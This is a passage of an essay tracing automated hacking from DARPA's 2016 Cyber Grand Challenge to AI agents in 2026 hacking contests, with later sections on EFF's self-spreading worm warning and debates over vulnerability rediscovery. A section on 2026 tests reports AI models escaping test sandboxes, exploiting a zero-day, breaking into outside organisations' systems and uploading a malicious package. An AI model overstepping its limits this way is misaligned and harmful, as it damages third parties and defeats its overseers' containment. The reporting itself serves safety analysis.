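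Walker was particularly impressed that one of the machines found a version of "crackaddr" in a contest program and proved that it could be exploited. Crackaddr was a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had used for years as an example of what automatic tools could not find.

Shellphish said Mechanical Phish did not exploit more programs mainly because its code had many errors and its method was too narrow. The system recognized a short list of crash types and had a few exploitation techniques for each. Like AEG, which Heelan had criticized for this in 2010, it could not arrange a program's memory before triggering a bug, so it relied on the fuzzer having done so by chance.

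### Last at DEF CON, by 1,321 points

The organizers of that year's DEF CON contest had adopted the Grand Challenge's format so that its winner could play against people. Mayhem started playing the day after its victory and finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. Carnegie Mellon's student team PPP won with 113,555. Brumley was also PPP's faculty mentor.

The team in 14th place had 73,368 points, and Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days, a respectable showing against some of the world's best hackers. But teams also earned points for programs that nobody exploited, so Mayhem's scoring 63% as many points as PPP doesn't mean that it was 63% as good.

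Brumley thought the machine was better at precise reasoning about complicated program states and people were better at deciding where to look. At one point PPP suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem wrote an exploit in a fraction of a second.

Shellphish had qualified for both contests and let Mechanical Phish work with its human players. The machine used the inputs that people typed while exploring a program as starting points for its own search. More than half the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish working from human input. In a 2017 paper, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried this with people who had no hacking skills. With their help, the machine found 56 bugs in a set of 85 programs, compared with 36 on its own. Unlike the machine, the helpers understood what a program was for, such as that a game has rules and a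 way to win.

### What people expected

On 9 December 2014, Walker told an audience in Washington that "the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine". Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines* (2014) compared such a win to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

In the summary of his August 2015 talk, *Machine vs. Machine*, Walker repeated DARPA's 2013 forecast that the first generation of Grand Challenge machines would be no match for experts, and wrote that they would not be able to defend real networks either. When Mayhem entered the DEF CON contest a year later, he said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

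Two of the contestants also expected people to remain necessary. In Motherboard's *The Rise of the Hackbots*, Andrew Ruef of the security company Trail of Bits said that people still had to tell the machines what kinds of bugs to look for. Brumley thought that a person would always have to invent new attacks and program them into the computer.

Defense One's *Hackers to Military* (2015) asked people at DEF CON in August 2015 when a machine would beat human hackers. All of them thought it would take years, but they differed on how many:

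- An observer who had worked in a university's security operations center said seven to ten years.
- Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, said probably at least a decade for a machine that could find and exploit flaws on any kind of system, without DECREE's restrictions.
- A hacker who was giving technical support to the contest said that some kinds of challenge would always be beyond machines. He mentioned logic errors, because a machine can't tell whether the programmer intended the behavior.

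On the night of the final, Walker said in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that he was confident the contest would "speed the day when networked attackers no longer have the inherent advantage". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. The next day he was more careful and said that automation "may someday" give the defense a fair fight.

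Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, watched the same final and was much less hopeful. He admired the engineering but saw no breakthroughs in it. Fuzzing had dominated, and only Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had solved some of the intermediate problems. He joked that in 15 years machines would be able to secure the 1980s, and he thought the final had probably shown an "asymptotic ceiling" on how much complexity these techniques could ever handle.

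The close scores, which he took as a sign that all the teams had much the same technology, were weak evidence, because under the scoring system even an idle machine would have finished within 5% of the winner. His point about the intermediate problems was better evidence because it concerned what the machines could solve.

### Machines in capture the flag by 2026

Machines built on language models eventually began to win hacking contests, starting with the easier ones. Most of these consist of separate puzzles, each with its own hidden flag, and the teams do not attack each other.

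In March 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's dangerous abilities, helped run a 20-puzzle contest open to people and AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that four of the seven agents solved 19 puzzles. The best agent finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one puzzle. AI did much worse in harder events. Anthropic entered its model Claude in the DEF CON qualifying round that April, and it solved no challenges. In a June contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

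By early 2026 the easier contests had changed greatly. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, where 16 teams solved every challenge. In 2025 only the winner had come close. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, and their agents solved most challenges within minutes of release. The winning team ran several models at once and used another model to pass useful findings between them. Shapira's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026) reports that it finished first of 688 teams, though the top 16 had the same score and were ranked by speed.

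Include Security's writer had come fifth in 2025, playing alone. He estimated that without AI he would have come about 75th in 2026. His agents solved almost everything with the instruction "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress". Ruef's machines, by contrast, needed hackers to specify what kind of bug to look for.

This kind of help is also cheap. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared autonomous agents with the human teams in another contest. The best agent would have placed second, for $95 in model fees. By mid-2026 the puzzle format was in trouble. Debono complained in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) that a puzzle leaderboard increasingly measured how much computing a team could buy. *The no-LLM policy* explains that LakeCTF, a university contest, banned language models because they were "too good".

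People still won the hardest events. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a human team solved all 36 challenges at a contest in November 2025, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster, however. In July 2026, an autonomous "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a leading South Korean contest, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026).

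A team that included Carnegie Mellon's hackers won at DEF CON in August 2025, its fourth title in a row, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2025). Include Security reported that language models helped greatly with two of the challenges and were not much use on the rest. In August 2026, Blue Water, a team drawn from six hacking groups, won with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, Georgia Tech reported.

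Blue Water may have had a good deal of help from AI. The qualifying round's rules that year allowed this as long as people led the work, according to a competitor's account, CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), so a fully autonomous machine may not have had a chance to win. Models have also improved since. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest practice network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The August 2026 DEF CON result is already a poor guide to what a machine could do there in 2027.

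Machines have done less well in contests to defend a network. In 2026 Anthropic entered up to 32 agents in a contest where teams of eight students protect computers against live attackers. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reported that the agents came seventh of 11. A year earlier, Claude came sixth of nine in a regional contest of the same kind. These contests are closer than puzzle-solving to what DARPA wanted from its machines, because defenders must keep services running for many hours while people try to break them.

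### Who was right

DARPA correctly forecast that the first machines would be no match for experts, and Walker correctly predicted that Mayhem would finish last. He deserves more credit for the second prediction, because it would have been wrong if Mayhem had scored 1,321 more points.

Walker's forecast about the "world series of hacking" was wrong on any ordinary meaning of "soon", because twelve years later no machine had won at DEF CON. If one wins in the next few years, the fairer verdict will be that he was right but early, though people will probably call the forecast farsighted. His own comparison with chess should have made him more patient. He told Communications of the ACM that the Grand Challenge was like the first all-machine chess tournament, held in 1970. Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, and the same 27-year gap counted from the Grand Challenge final in 2016 would end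 in 2043.

The hackers at DEF CON did better, since they were right that it would take years. The observer's range of seven to ten years ran from August 2022 to August 2025, and in March 2025 AI agents beat most of the human teams in an open contest. He was right if he meant ordinary human teams, but too optimistic if he meant the best ones. Bilzor predicted at least a decade, which has held up. The hacker who thought logic errors would always be out of reach correctly identified what the machines of 2016 lacked, but he didn't allow for a different kind of machine. He was wrong, as Anthropic's model has since found logic errors in Firefox.

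Aitel's predicted ceiling is harder to score because he gave no measure of complexity. The evidence mostly supports him about fuzzing and symbolic execution. Böhme and Falk later found that adding computing power soon stops helping a fuzzer, and Shellphish doubted that its patching tool would work well on large real programs. Fuzzing later found tens of thousands of bugs, but mainly because people ran it on much more software, so the total is weak evidence of how complicated a bug it could find. The ceiling did not apply to automation as a whole. DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real open-source software, and its winner added language models to the older methods.

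Walker's forecast that attackers would lose their inherent advantage is too vague to test. He gave no date, and he said only that the contest would bring that day closer. Even if defenders gained the advantage, nobody could tell how much one contest in 2016 had contributed.

### Were the machines like the first driverless cars?

Walker often compared the Grand Challenge to DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars, whose entrants were not ready for the highway either. No car finished that race, but five finished the next one in 2005, and in 2020 a driverless taxi service opened to the general public in Phoenix. The comparison was a good answer to people who expected Mayhem to protect real networks immediately. Shellphish's team also accepted it, and thought their prototype would struggle with real software as much as the first driverless cars, built for the desert, would have struggled in a city.

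The Cyber Grand Challenge was less useful as a forecast. DARPA repeated its desert race for driverless cars within two years, which showed how fast the cars were improving. It never repeated the Cyber Grand Challenge on the same terms, so nobody knows how well the machines of 2016 would have done with two more years of work. The scoring also made progress harder to see, because a machine that did nothing would have come third in the Las Vegas final.

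The larger problem with the comparison to driverless cars is that an attacker can use a far less reliable machine than a defender can. A driverless car is of little use until it drives safely almost every time. The same is true of a machine that patches software, since few administrators would accept patches that sometimes break their systems. Mechanical Phish failed to exploit 67 of 82 programs, but an intruder may need only one success, as the EFF pointed out in 2016. If automatic defense took as long to develop as driverless cars, automatic attack could be useful much sooner.

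## Products, rival contests and safety warnings after the Grand Challenge, 2016 to 2026

DARPA did not hold a second Cyber Grand Challenge. Cary (2021) explains in *Robot Hacking Games*, a report for the Georgetown University research center CSET, that DARPA uses such challenges to find the best technology at one moment and does not intend them to be annual. DARPA moved work on exploits and patches into separate projects, which left little public incentive to build a machine that combined them. Five years after the final, Schneier wrote in a blog post, also called *Robot Hacking Games*, that he had "no idea" whether his earlier prediction about these machines was still on track.

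### Three hundred helpers and a pizza menu

After input from human players helped Mechanical Phish at DEF CON, some of the people behind it, including Shoshitaishvili, wanted to know whether people with no hacking skills could help too. Their system, HaCRS (human-assisted cyber reasoning system), runs the analysis and gives people small tasks when it gets stuck, whereas security researchers normally run an analysis themselves and use tools for parts of it.

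The workers' job was to supply better starting inputs. AFL, the fuzzer inside Mechanical Phish, works best when it starts from inputs that already use much of the program. Mechanical Phish had nobody to provide them, so it had started from the single word "fuzz". HaCRS gave each worker a short description of a program, records of earlier sessions with it, a list of messages it could print but that nobody had yet triggered, and a window to type in. A worker succeeded by reaching code that no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer then changed what the worker had typed, and other workers could see and build on the results.

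The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Just over 300 took part, and the researchers spent about $2,000 on them across all experiments. Five computer science students also helped with some of the programs.

| Who or what searched | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Untrained workers | 0 |
| Untrained workers and students | 1 |
| Fuzzer | 28 |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 |
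| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

On their own, the human workers crashed almost none of the programs, but their inputs helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did. One program took pizza orders and expected a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The workers reached 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automatic methods. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. The workers took its depressing opening message as a hint and typed some of the forbidden words. AFL found the program's buffer overflow within an hour when it started from the workers' inputs, but not when it started from machine-generated ones.

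The test favored the helpers somewhat. The researchers chose these 85 programs from DARPA's 250 because people could read and type the input, and the workers saw descriptions that the machine couldn't use. The figures count crashes, which would have taken more work to turn into exploits. Still, $2,000 bought a large improvement. The machine had lacked everyday knowledge, such as how people order pizza, and language models later supplied much of that without the workers.

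### CHESS against one expert team

DARPA tried a similar approach in April 2018 with a 42-month project called CHESS, short for Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security. According to DARPA's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018), experts needed hundreds or thousands of hours to find each vulnerability, and existing tools could find only a few kinds without help. Researchers would study how expert hackers reason and build tools that detect gaps in their own information and present them so that a person could fill them. Dustin Fraze, who led the project, said this could enable "expert hacker-level vulnerability analysis at machine speeds".

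For the first test, in August 2020, the company Cromulence wrote 15 programs, including web and mail servers, and planted flaws in them. Six teams used the CHESS tools on these programs, and one team of experienced researchers served as a control. Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021) reports that the control team produced 14 accepted proofs of vulnerabilities, covering 11 programs. The six CHESS teams together produced 12, covering five programs, with eight for the same program. Each side had one patch accepted.

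That program yielded so many proofs partly because Cromulence had made unintended mistakes in it. For example, the login check let in anyone who gave a username not on file. The control team and two of the CHESS teams found this flaw, which would not have crashed the program.

The comparison is a little unfair to CHESS because this was the first of three phases, the CHESS teams spent less than an hour each on two of the programs, and parts of their system did not support some of the ways the programs read data. Even so, one expert team had clearly beaten six teams with the new tools, and Fraze's goal was still far from met. Language models came closer to that goal a few years later, mostly by learning from text that people had already written.

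Arizona State University's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool*, an article about one of the CHESS teams, compares the project to "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as one side. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add little, so the comparison may fit the project in a way the writer didn't intend.

### Mayhem and Cyberdyne on real software

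ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a product. In *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, a ForAllSecure engineer describes trying it on objdump, a tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. Others had already fuzzed objdump heavily, and reports of new bugs had become rare. Mayhem found more than ten new bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation, and three of them could corrupt memory. The company chose which experiment to publish, but other fuzzers had missed these bugs.

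Mayhem still needed a person to do the triage, which meant sorting crashes and deciding which ones mattered. Each morning the engineer went through the night's crashes, reported the bugs, added the maintainer's fixes and started again. To avoid counting the same mistake twice, they reported only one or two bugs at a time for each file format. This worked because objdump's maintainer fixed bugs within days.

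The Pentagon gave ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to look for bugs in military software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. ForAllSecure's Mayhem found a flaw in aircraft software in minutes, and the manufacturer fixed it, according to Packet Storm's item of the same title. But Mayhem worked only on programs for Linux-based systems, and Brumley presented it as a way to make experts more productive, not to replace them.

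The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bugcrowd, which organizes outside hackers to test its customers' software, bought it in November 2025. Mayhem Security had raised $38 million by then, or $36 million according to The Stack. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* puts its staff at 11, which is small for a company that grew from the winner of the Grand Challenge. The price is not public, so it is unclear whether the investors made money.

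It also had to compete with free tools. Google launched OSS-Fuzz four months after the final. Microsoft announced Project Springfield, a commercial cloud service based on SAGE, in September 2016 and replaced it in 2020 with OneFuzz, a free tool that users ran themselves.

Trail of Bits used its machine, Cyberdyne, for consulting work. In August 2016 Mozilla hired the company to audit zlib, a compression library inside most browsers and PDF viewers. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) say they believe this was the first paid automated security audit.

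Cyberdyne could analyze only programs for DECREE, the contest's simplified operating system. Zlib needs files, a clock and much else that DECREE doesn't have. The engineers rebuilt zlib for DECREE rather than rebuild Cyberdyne for Linux, and wrote substitutes for the missing functions. Most of these simply returned success or "not available", but a few had to be realistic. The clock, for instance, could not run backward. The engineers also wrote small programs to call zlib's functions, much like the fuzz targets in OSS-Fuzz. They did all of this by hand, and had to do it again for almost every new piece of software.

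Cyberdyne found no memory errors in zlib 1.2.8. Goodman and Dinaburg say the audit cost thousands of dollars less than a human one, and they concluded that the code they had assessed was "highly unlikely" to contain such errors. That was too confident, because a memory error later catalogued as CVE-2018-25032 affects zlib's compression code in versions before 1.2.12. Cyberdyne's tests had run only 44% of the lines in the main compression file.

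### More bugs than time

Before the Grand Challenge final, Walker said that vulnerabilities went unnoticed for an average of 312 days, and DARPA hoped to reduce that to minutes, according to ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?*. Five years later, Cary found that organisations were using only parts of the technology, mainly to find flaws. They didn't trust it to patch software automatically, and people still did much of the work of writing exploits.

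Many customers also had little use for a longer list of flaws. SoS-VO notes that the Pentagon found critical vulnerabilities in almost every weapons system it tested between 2012 and 2017. A better bug finder mostly adds to such a customer's repair backlog, as happened with Debian.

Luis Corrons of the security company Panda told ITPro in 2016 that automation would find and fix more flaws, but that researchers would still have to look for the more complex ones. He was right about the next several years. Goodman and Dinaburg's main forecast, that cheap automated testing would reach individual developers and open-source projects, was also right, though they deserve limited credit because OSS-Fuzz already existed and they cited it. They also imagined software sold with a label such as "audited with Cyberdyne to 99.99 percent branch coverage", which would reward companies for writing secure code.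 No such label has come into common use, but they set no date, so this forecast could still come true.

### China's Robot Hacking Games

China did repeat the contest. Cary counts at least seven Robot Hacking Games between 2017 and 2021, or at least a dozen events including preliminary rounds. Xu Guibao, an influential government adviser, had called Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams the "AlphaGo incident" of cybersecurity, after the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Xu's comparison was exaggerated, since Mayhem finished last. Xu urged China to build such machines, and official plans soon called for AI in cybersecurity.

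The first games took place in Wuhan in late 2017 and closely copied DARPA's, down to the colored lights on the server racks. Only three of the 22 teams came from abroad, including one Grand Challenge finalist. A team from the National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had entered code published by a Grand Challenge contestant.

China's security and education ministries oversaw the early contests, and the military became increasingly involved from 2019. A military laboratory ran the 2021 Zongheng Cup, which included matches between teams of two people and a machine. CHESS was also based on the idea of people and machines working together. Prizes were small, about $50,000, but Cary argues that universities and companies had strong political reasons to take part.

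Cary thought these contests could help China find flaws before its rivals and suggested that the United States invest more, perhaps through new public competitions. DARPA announced one, the AI Cyber Challenge, two years later. Cary had less evidence about what the Chinese machines could do. Contests show that a government wants a technology and knows who is good at building it, but not that it has working tools. Cary wrote that nobody had yet assembled a complete one.

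### The worm that EFF imagined

The gap between DECREE and real operating systems, which Trail of Bits had to bridge by hand, was also a safety barrier, as the EFF pointed out in a post on the day of the 2016 final. The lawyer Nate Cardozo and the technologists Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula wrote the post, according to Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ*. They thought the contest machines posed little danger because someone would have to modify them heavily before they could attack ordinary computers, but they worried about later machines without that limit.

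EFF had in mind the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. Its author had chosen a few flaws for it to use, so fixing those flaws was enough to stop it. EFF imagined a modern version that would find new zero-days as it spread, and that someone might create deliberately or "perhaps even accidentally".

Cheap connected devices would be the easiest targets. A hacker might need days or weeks to break into an unpopular model of thermostat and would gain control of only a few low-value devices, so nobody bothers. A machine that could break into any software it encountered would remove that protection and could attack a whole class of devices, such as all those with a certain type of processor. EFF mentioned dolls, tea kettles, gas pumps and traffic lights among the devices at risk.

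The obvious defense, a machine that patches as fast as the worm attacks, would not help the many devices that can't receive updates. A network filter could block attacks before they reached a device, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the network decrypted everything at the firewall, which creates other security problems. Manufacturers could also release a "good" virus that repairs devices as it spreads, but EFF thought this might cause legal trouble and would surprise the owners.

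EFF did not want DARPA to stop, but it asked researchers to consider how easily someone could turn a defensive tool into an attacking one, how common its targets were and how easily they could be patched, and what would happen if the tool leaked to criminals or "escaped onto the public Internet". It said precautions should increase with the danger, as they do in biology, and that the most dangerous research might belong on machines with no network connection. EFF also called for a meeting like the one in 1975 at Asilomar, California, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA.

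The closest thing to such a meeting may have been a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, which covered drones and autonomous weapons as well as hacking. The resulting report had 26 authors, including Eckersley and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic.

### WannaLaugh and the five-year horizon

That report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, that is, by February 2023. Its main argument about hacking extends EFF's point about thermostats. Attackers usually have to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few, because careful attacks take skilled labor. If AI does that labor, they can make careful attacks on many people. The report predicted this for fraudulent emails as well as software flaws.

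In one scenario, researchers use neural networks to guide fuzzers towards interesting parts of a program. Large companies and some governments benefit first, but after a year or two criminal groups in eastern Europe use the same method to supply their malware, WannaLaugh, with dozens of new exploits. The malware waits inside connected household devices for phones and laptops to join the same network. It infects hundreds of millions of machines, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. Software makers then send out a program that hunts down the malware, and this disables millions more devices.

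Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to count WannaLaugh as wrong because nothing like it had happened by 2023. Their direct forecasts were vaguer. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but thought the pace of progress made such attacks likely "soon". Attackers do now use AI, so this was right, though "soon" is too vague to judge the timing. They also agreed with DARPA that machines would get better at hacking "rapidly", especially through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. This looked doubtful in 2021, when Cary wrote that the technology had produced nothing impressive that the public knew of. By 2026 the forecast looked much better, although most of the progress came from language models.

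The report also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The forecast had a deadline but is too vague to test, because victims can seldom tell AI from simple automation, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, and the respondents may have disagreed about what counts as AI.

### Why no such worm appeared

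In the years after EFF's post, no publicly known worm found new flaws for itself, but EFF was right about the targets. Later in 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by logging in with a list of factory-set passwords. WannaCry, the ransomware that the name WannaLaugh plays on, spread around the world in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Attackers could do extensive damage with known weaknesses, so they had little reason to build a machine that discovered new ones.

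The machines were also not good enough. Mechanical Phish had failed to exploit most of the contest programs, even with 64 servers. A worm could not have carried such a system from thermostat to thermostat, because a thermostat has far too little computing power to run it. Someone would also have had to adapt the system to each kind of device, as Trail of Bits did for zlib. WannaLaugh avoids part of this problem because the criminals use their own computers to look for flaws and send the finished exploits to the malware. This is more realistic than EFF's worm, but it still requires a fuzzer that produces dozens of good exploits, and there was no visible sign that criminals had one.

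A skilled attacker may also prefer not to release a worm, because each new victim gives defenders another chance to notice the attack and discover the flaw behind it. A spy who uses the same zero-day on only a few targets can keep it secret for longer.

### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

EFF had asked about a tool that escapes onto the internet, and OpenAI reported such a case in 2026. It announced on 21 July that its models had used a zero-day to break out of a sealed test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test.

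Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. It later disclosed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access and it took unauthorized actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

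These events resemble EFF's warning in that nobody intended them and the developers did not stop them at the time. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not find it until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything either. OpenAI's models also used a new flaw to reach systems outside their own, which was what EFF had feared most.

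But none of the models is known to have spread copies of itself. The closest case was a malicious package that an Anthropic model uploaded to a public library of Python code. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. The package did not create new packages, and the library's security checks removed it. The models attacked servers that companies could repair, rather than devices that nobody can patch. In its July report, Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and had not used complex vulnerabilities.

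The companies had given the models a task, and the models pursued it too far. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what their makers intend. In September, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's admission that its models are not "perfectly aligned". EFF had worried mainly about criminals and leaked code, and did not discuss a tool that would misjudge whether its surroundings were real.

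EFF's advice has held up better than its scenario. DARPA kept its 2016 machines off every outside network, although they could barely have harmed an ordinary computer. Ten years later, companies tested far more capable systems behind software barriers that failed or had been left open. EFF named the right precaution, but its scenario can't be scored as a forecast because it only asked what would happen if a tool escaped.

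The scenario of a self-spreading worm had no date, so it could still happen. The worm would still need somewhere to run a large language model, because a device like a thermostat can't run one. It could use stolen accounts at an AI company, which the company could close, or a downloadable model on servers it had broken into, which would be much harder to shut down. In 2016, the worm's author would also have had to invent the system that finds the flaws.

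## Whether software can run out of flaws: a debate from 2004 to 2026

The EFF hoped in 2016 that automatic search would let defenders scan their software and fix it before attackers broke in. This could work if a program has so few flaws that a defender can find nearly all of them, or if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones. Otherwise, a defender may fix hundreds of flaws and leave attackers with almost as many to choose from as before. Researchers have argued about this since 2004 and still don't know how many flaws any large program has.

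### Twenty flaws or two thousand

Suppose a program has N flaws. A defender and an attacker search it separately, and each is as likely to find one flaw as another. The defender finds and fixes ten. The attacker finds three and needs only one that the defender hasn't fixed. Each flaw the attacker finds has a 10/N chance of being one the defender also found, which is the rate of rediscovery in this model.

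| | N = 20 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of rediscovery after ten fixes | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the attacker still has a working flaw | 89% | almost 100% |
| Fixes needed to bring that chance below 50% | 17 | 1,588 |

In the larger program, ten fixes make almost no difference. Even in the smaller one, the defender has to fix 17 of the 20 flaws before the attacker is more likely to fail than succeed.

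The results change if the two sides don't search at random. Suppose both use the same tool, and it can find only 20 of the 2,000 flaws. Fixing ten of those 20 removes half of what the attacker could find, just as in the small program. But if the attacker switches to a tool that finds different flaws, the other 1,980 are still there.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, doubted that looking for flaws did any good. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), he pointed out that publishing a flaw with its fix also informs attackers, while many machines stay unpatched for months. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless someone malicious finds it as well. Let p be the chance of that, C_pub the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv the damage from secret attacks before it. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

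p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 50%. If p is 10%, secret attacks have to do more than nine times as much damage. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less damage than public ones, because a victim would eventually notice and report the flaw. He added that even if someone eventually rediscovers every flaw, most people would rather have the damage later than now.

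To estimate p, he checked whether people found fewer flaws as a program got older, which would suggest that they were using up the supply. He found no clear decline in any of four operating systems, each with between 39 and 111 known flaws in a public database. He then grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. Finally, he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline. The curve he fitted implies that the supply halves in about 2.8 years, although his paper gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.

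Rescorla had shown that any decline was hard to detect, not that there was none. With 39 flaws spread over a few years, a slow decline would be easy to miss. He acknowledged this and asked for better data. He also limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. His argument is weaker today for software that updates itself because, as he pointed out, faster patching reduces the damage after publication.

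### OpenBSD's old flaws

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter collected better data on one system, OpenBSD, a relative of FreeBSD whose developers have long made security a priority. For their 2006 paper, *Milk or Wine*, they searched the source code by hand to find when each reported flaw had entered it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 40.

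This is good evidence of a slow decline. Half the old flaws reported had taken at least 2.6 years to find. The estimate of 67.6% is less certain, because only one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried was accurate enough to use.

They also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could be due to lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people submitting security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore mean that there were fewer flaws to find or that fewer people were working on them.

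The decline seems to have continued. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. Yet in 2026 a language model found flaws in Firefox that years of fuzzing had missed. A program can still have many flaws that a new method would find, even when existing methods find fewer and fewer.

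### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depended on rediscovery being rare. On a mailing list in June 2004, a critic replied that, in his own experience, different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder, then checked public reports or wrote to the finders to confirm that they had worked separately. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used about 200 zero-days that their employer, the research institute RAND, had obtained. According to Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power*, 40% of them were still not public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used records for Chrome,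 Android and other software.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with two or three separate finders before the patch, 2002–2004 | 7.7% (14 of 182) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret zero-days that an outsider had found after a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws found more than once, all software | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
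| Herr and colleagues | The same, Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

The rates cover different lengths of time, so they are not directly comparable. Ozment could count a second finder only if that person reported the flaw before Microsoft released its patch, which took between 43 and 758 days for these 14 flaws. Microsoft may also have left some finders out of its credits. His 7.7% is therefore probably too low, but it was high enough to show that rediscovery was not negligible.

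RAND's sample probably contains flaws that are unusually hard to find, since somebody had chosen to keep them and write exploits for them. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's estimate that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. If outsiders had found a steady 5.7% a year, which is RAND's other figure, the average would be about 17 years, so either the rate was not steady or the two figures count different things.

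People in the exploit trade also disputed RAND's estimates of how long exploits last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three. He had seen many exploits expire, but he also sold replacements, and he may have dealt mostly in exploits for popular programs, where many other people were looking for flaws.

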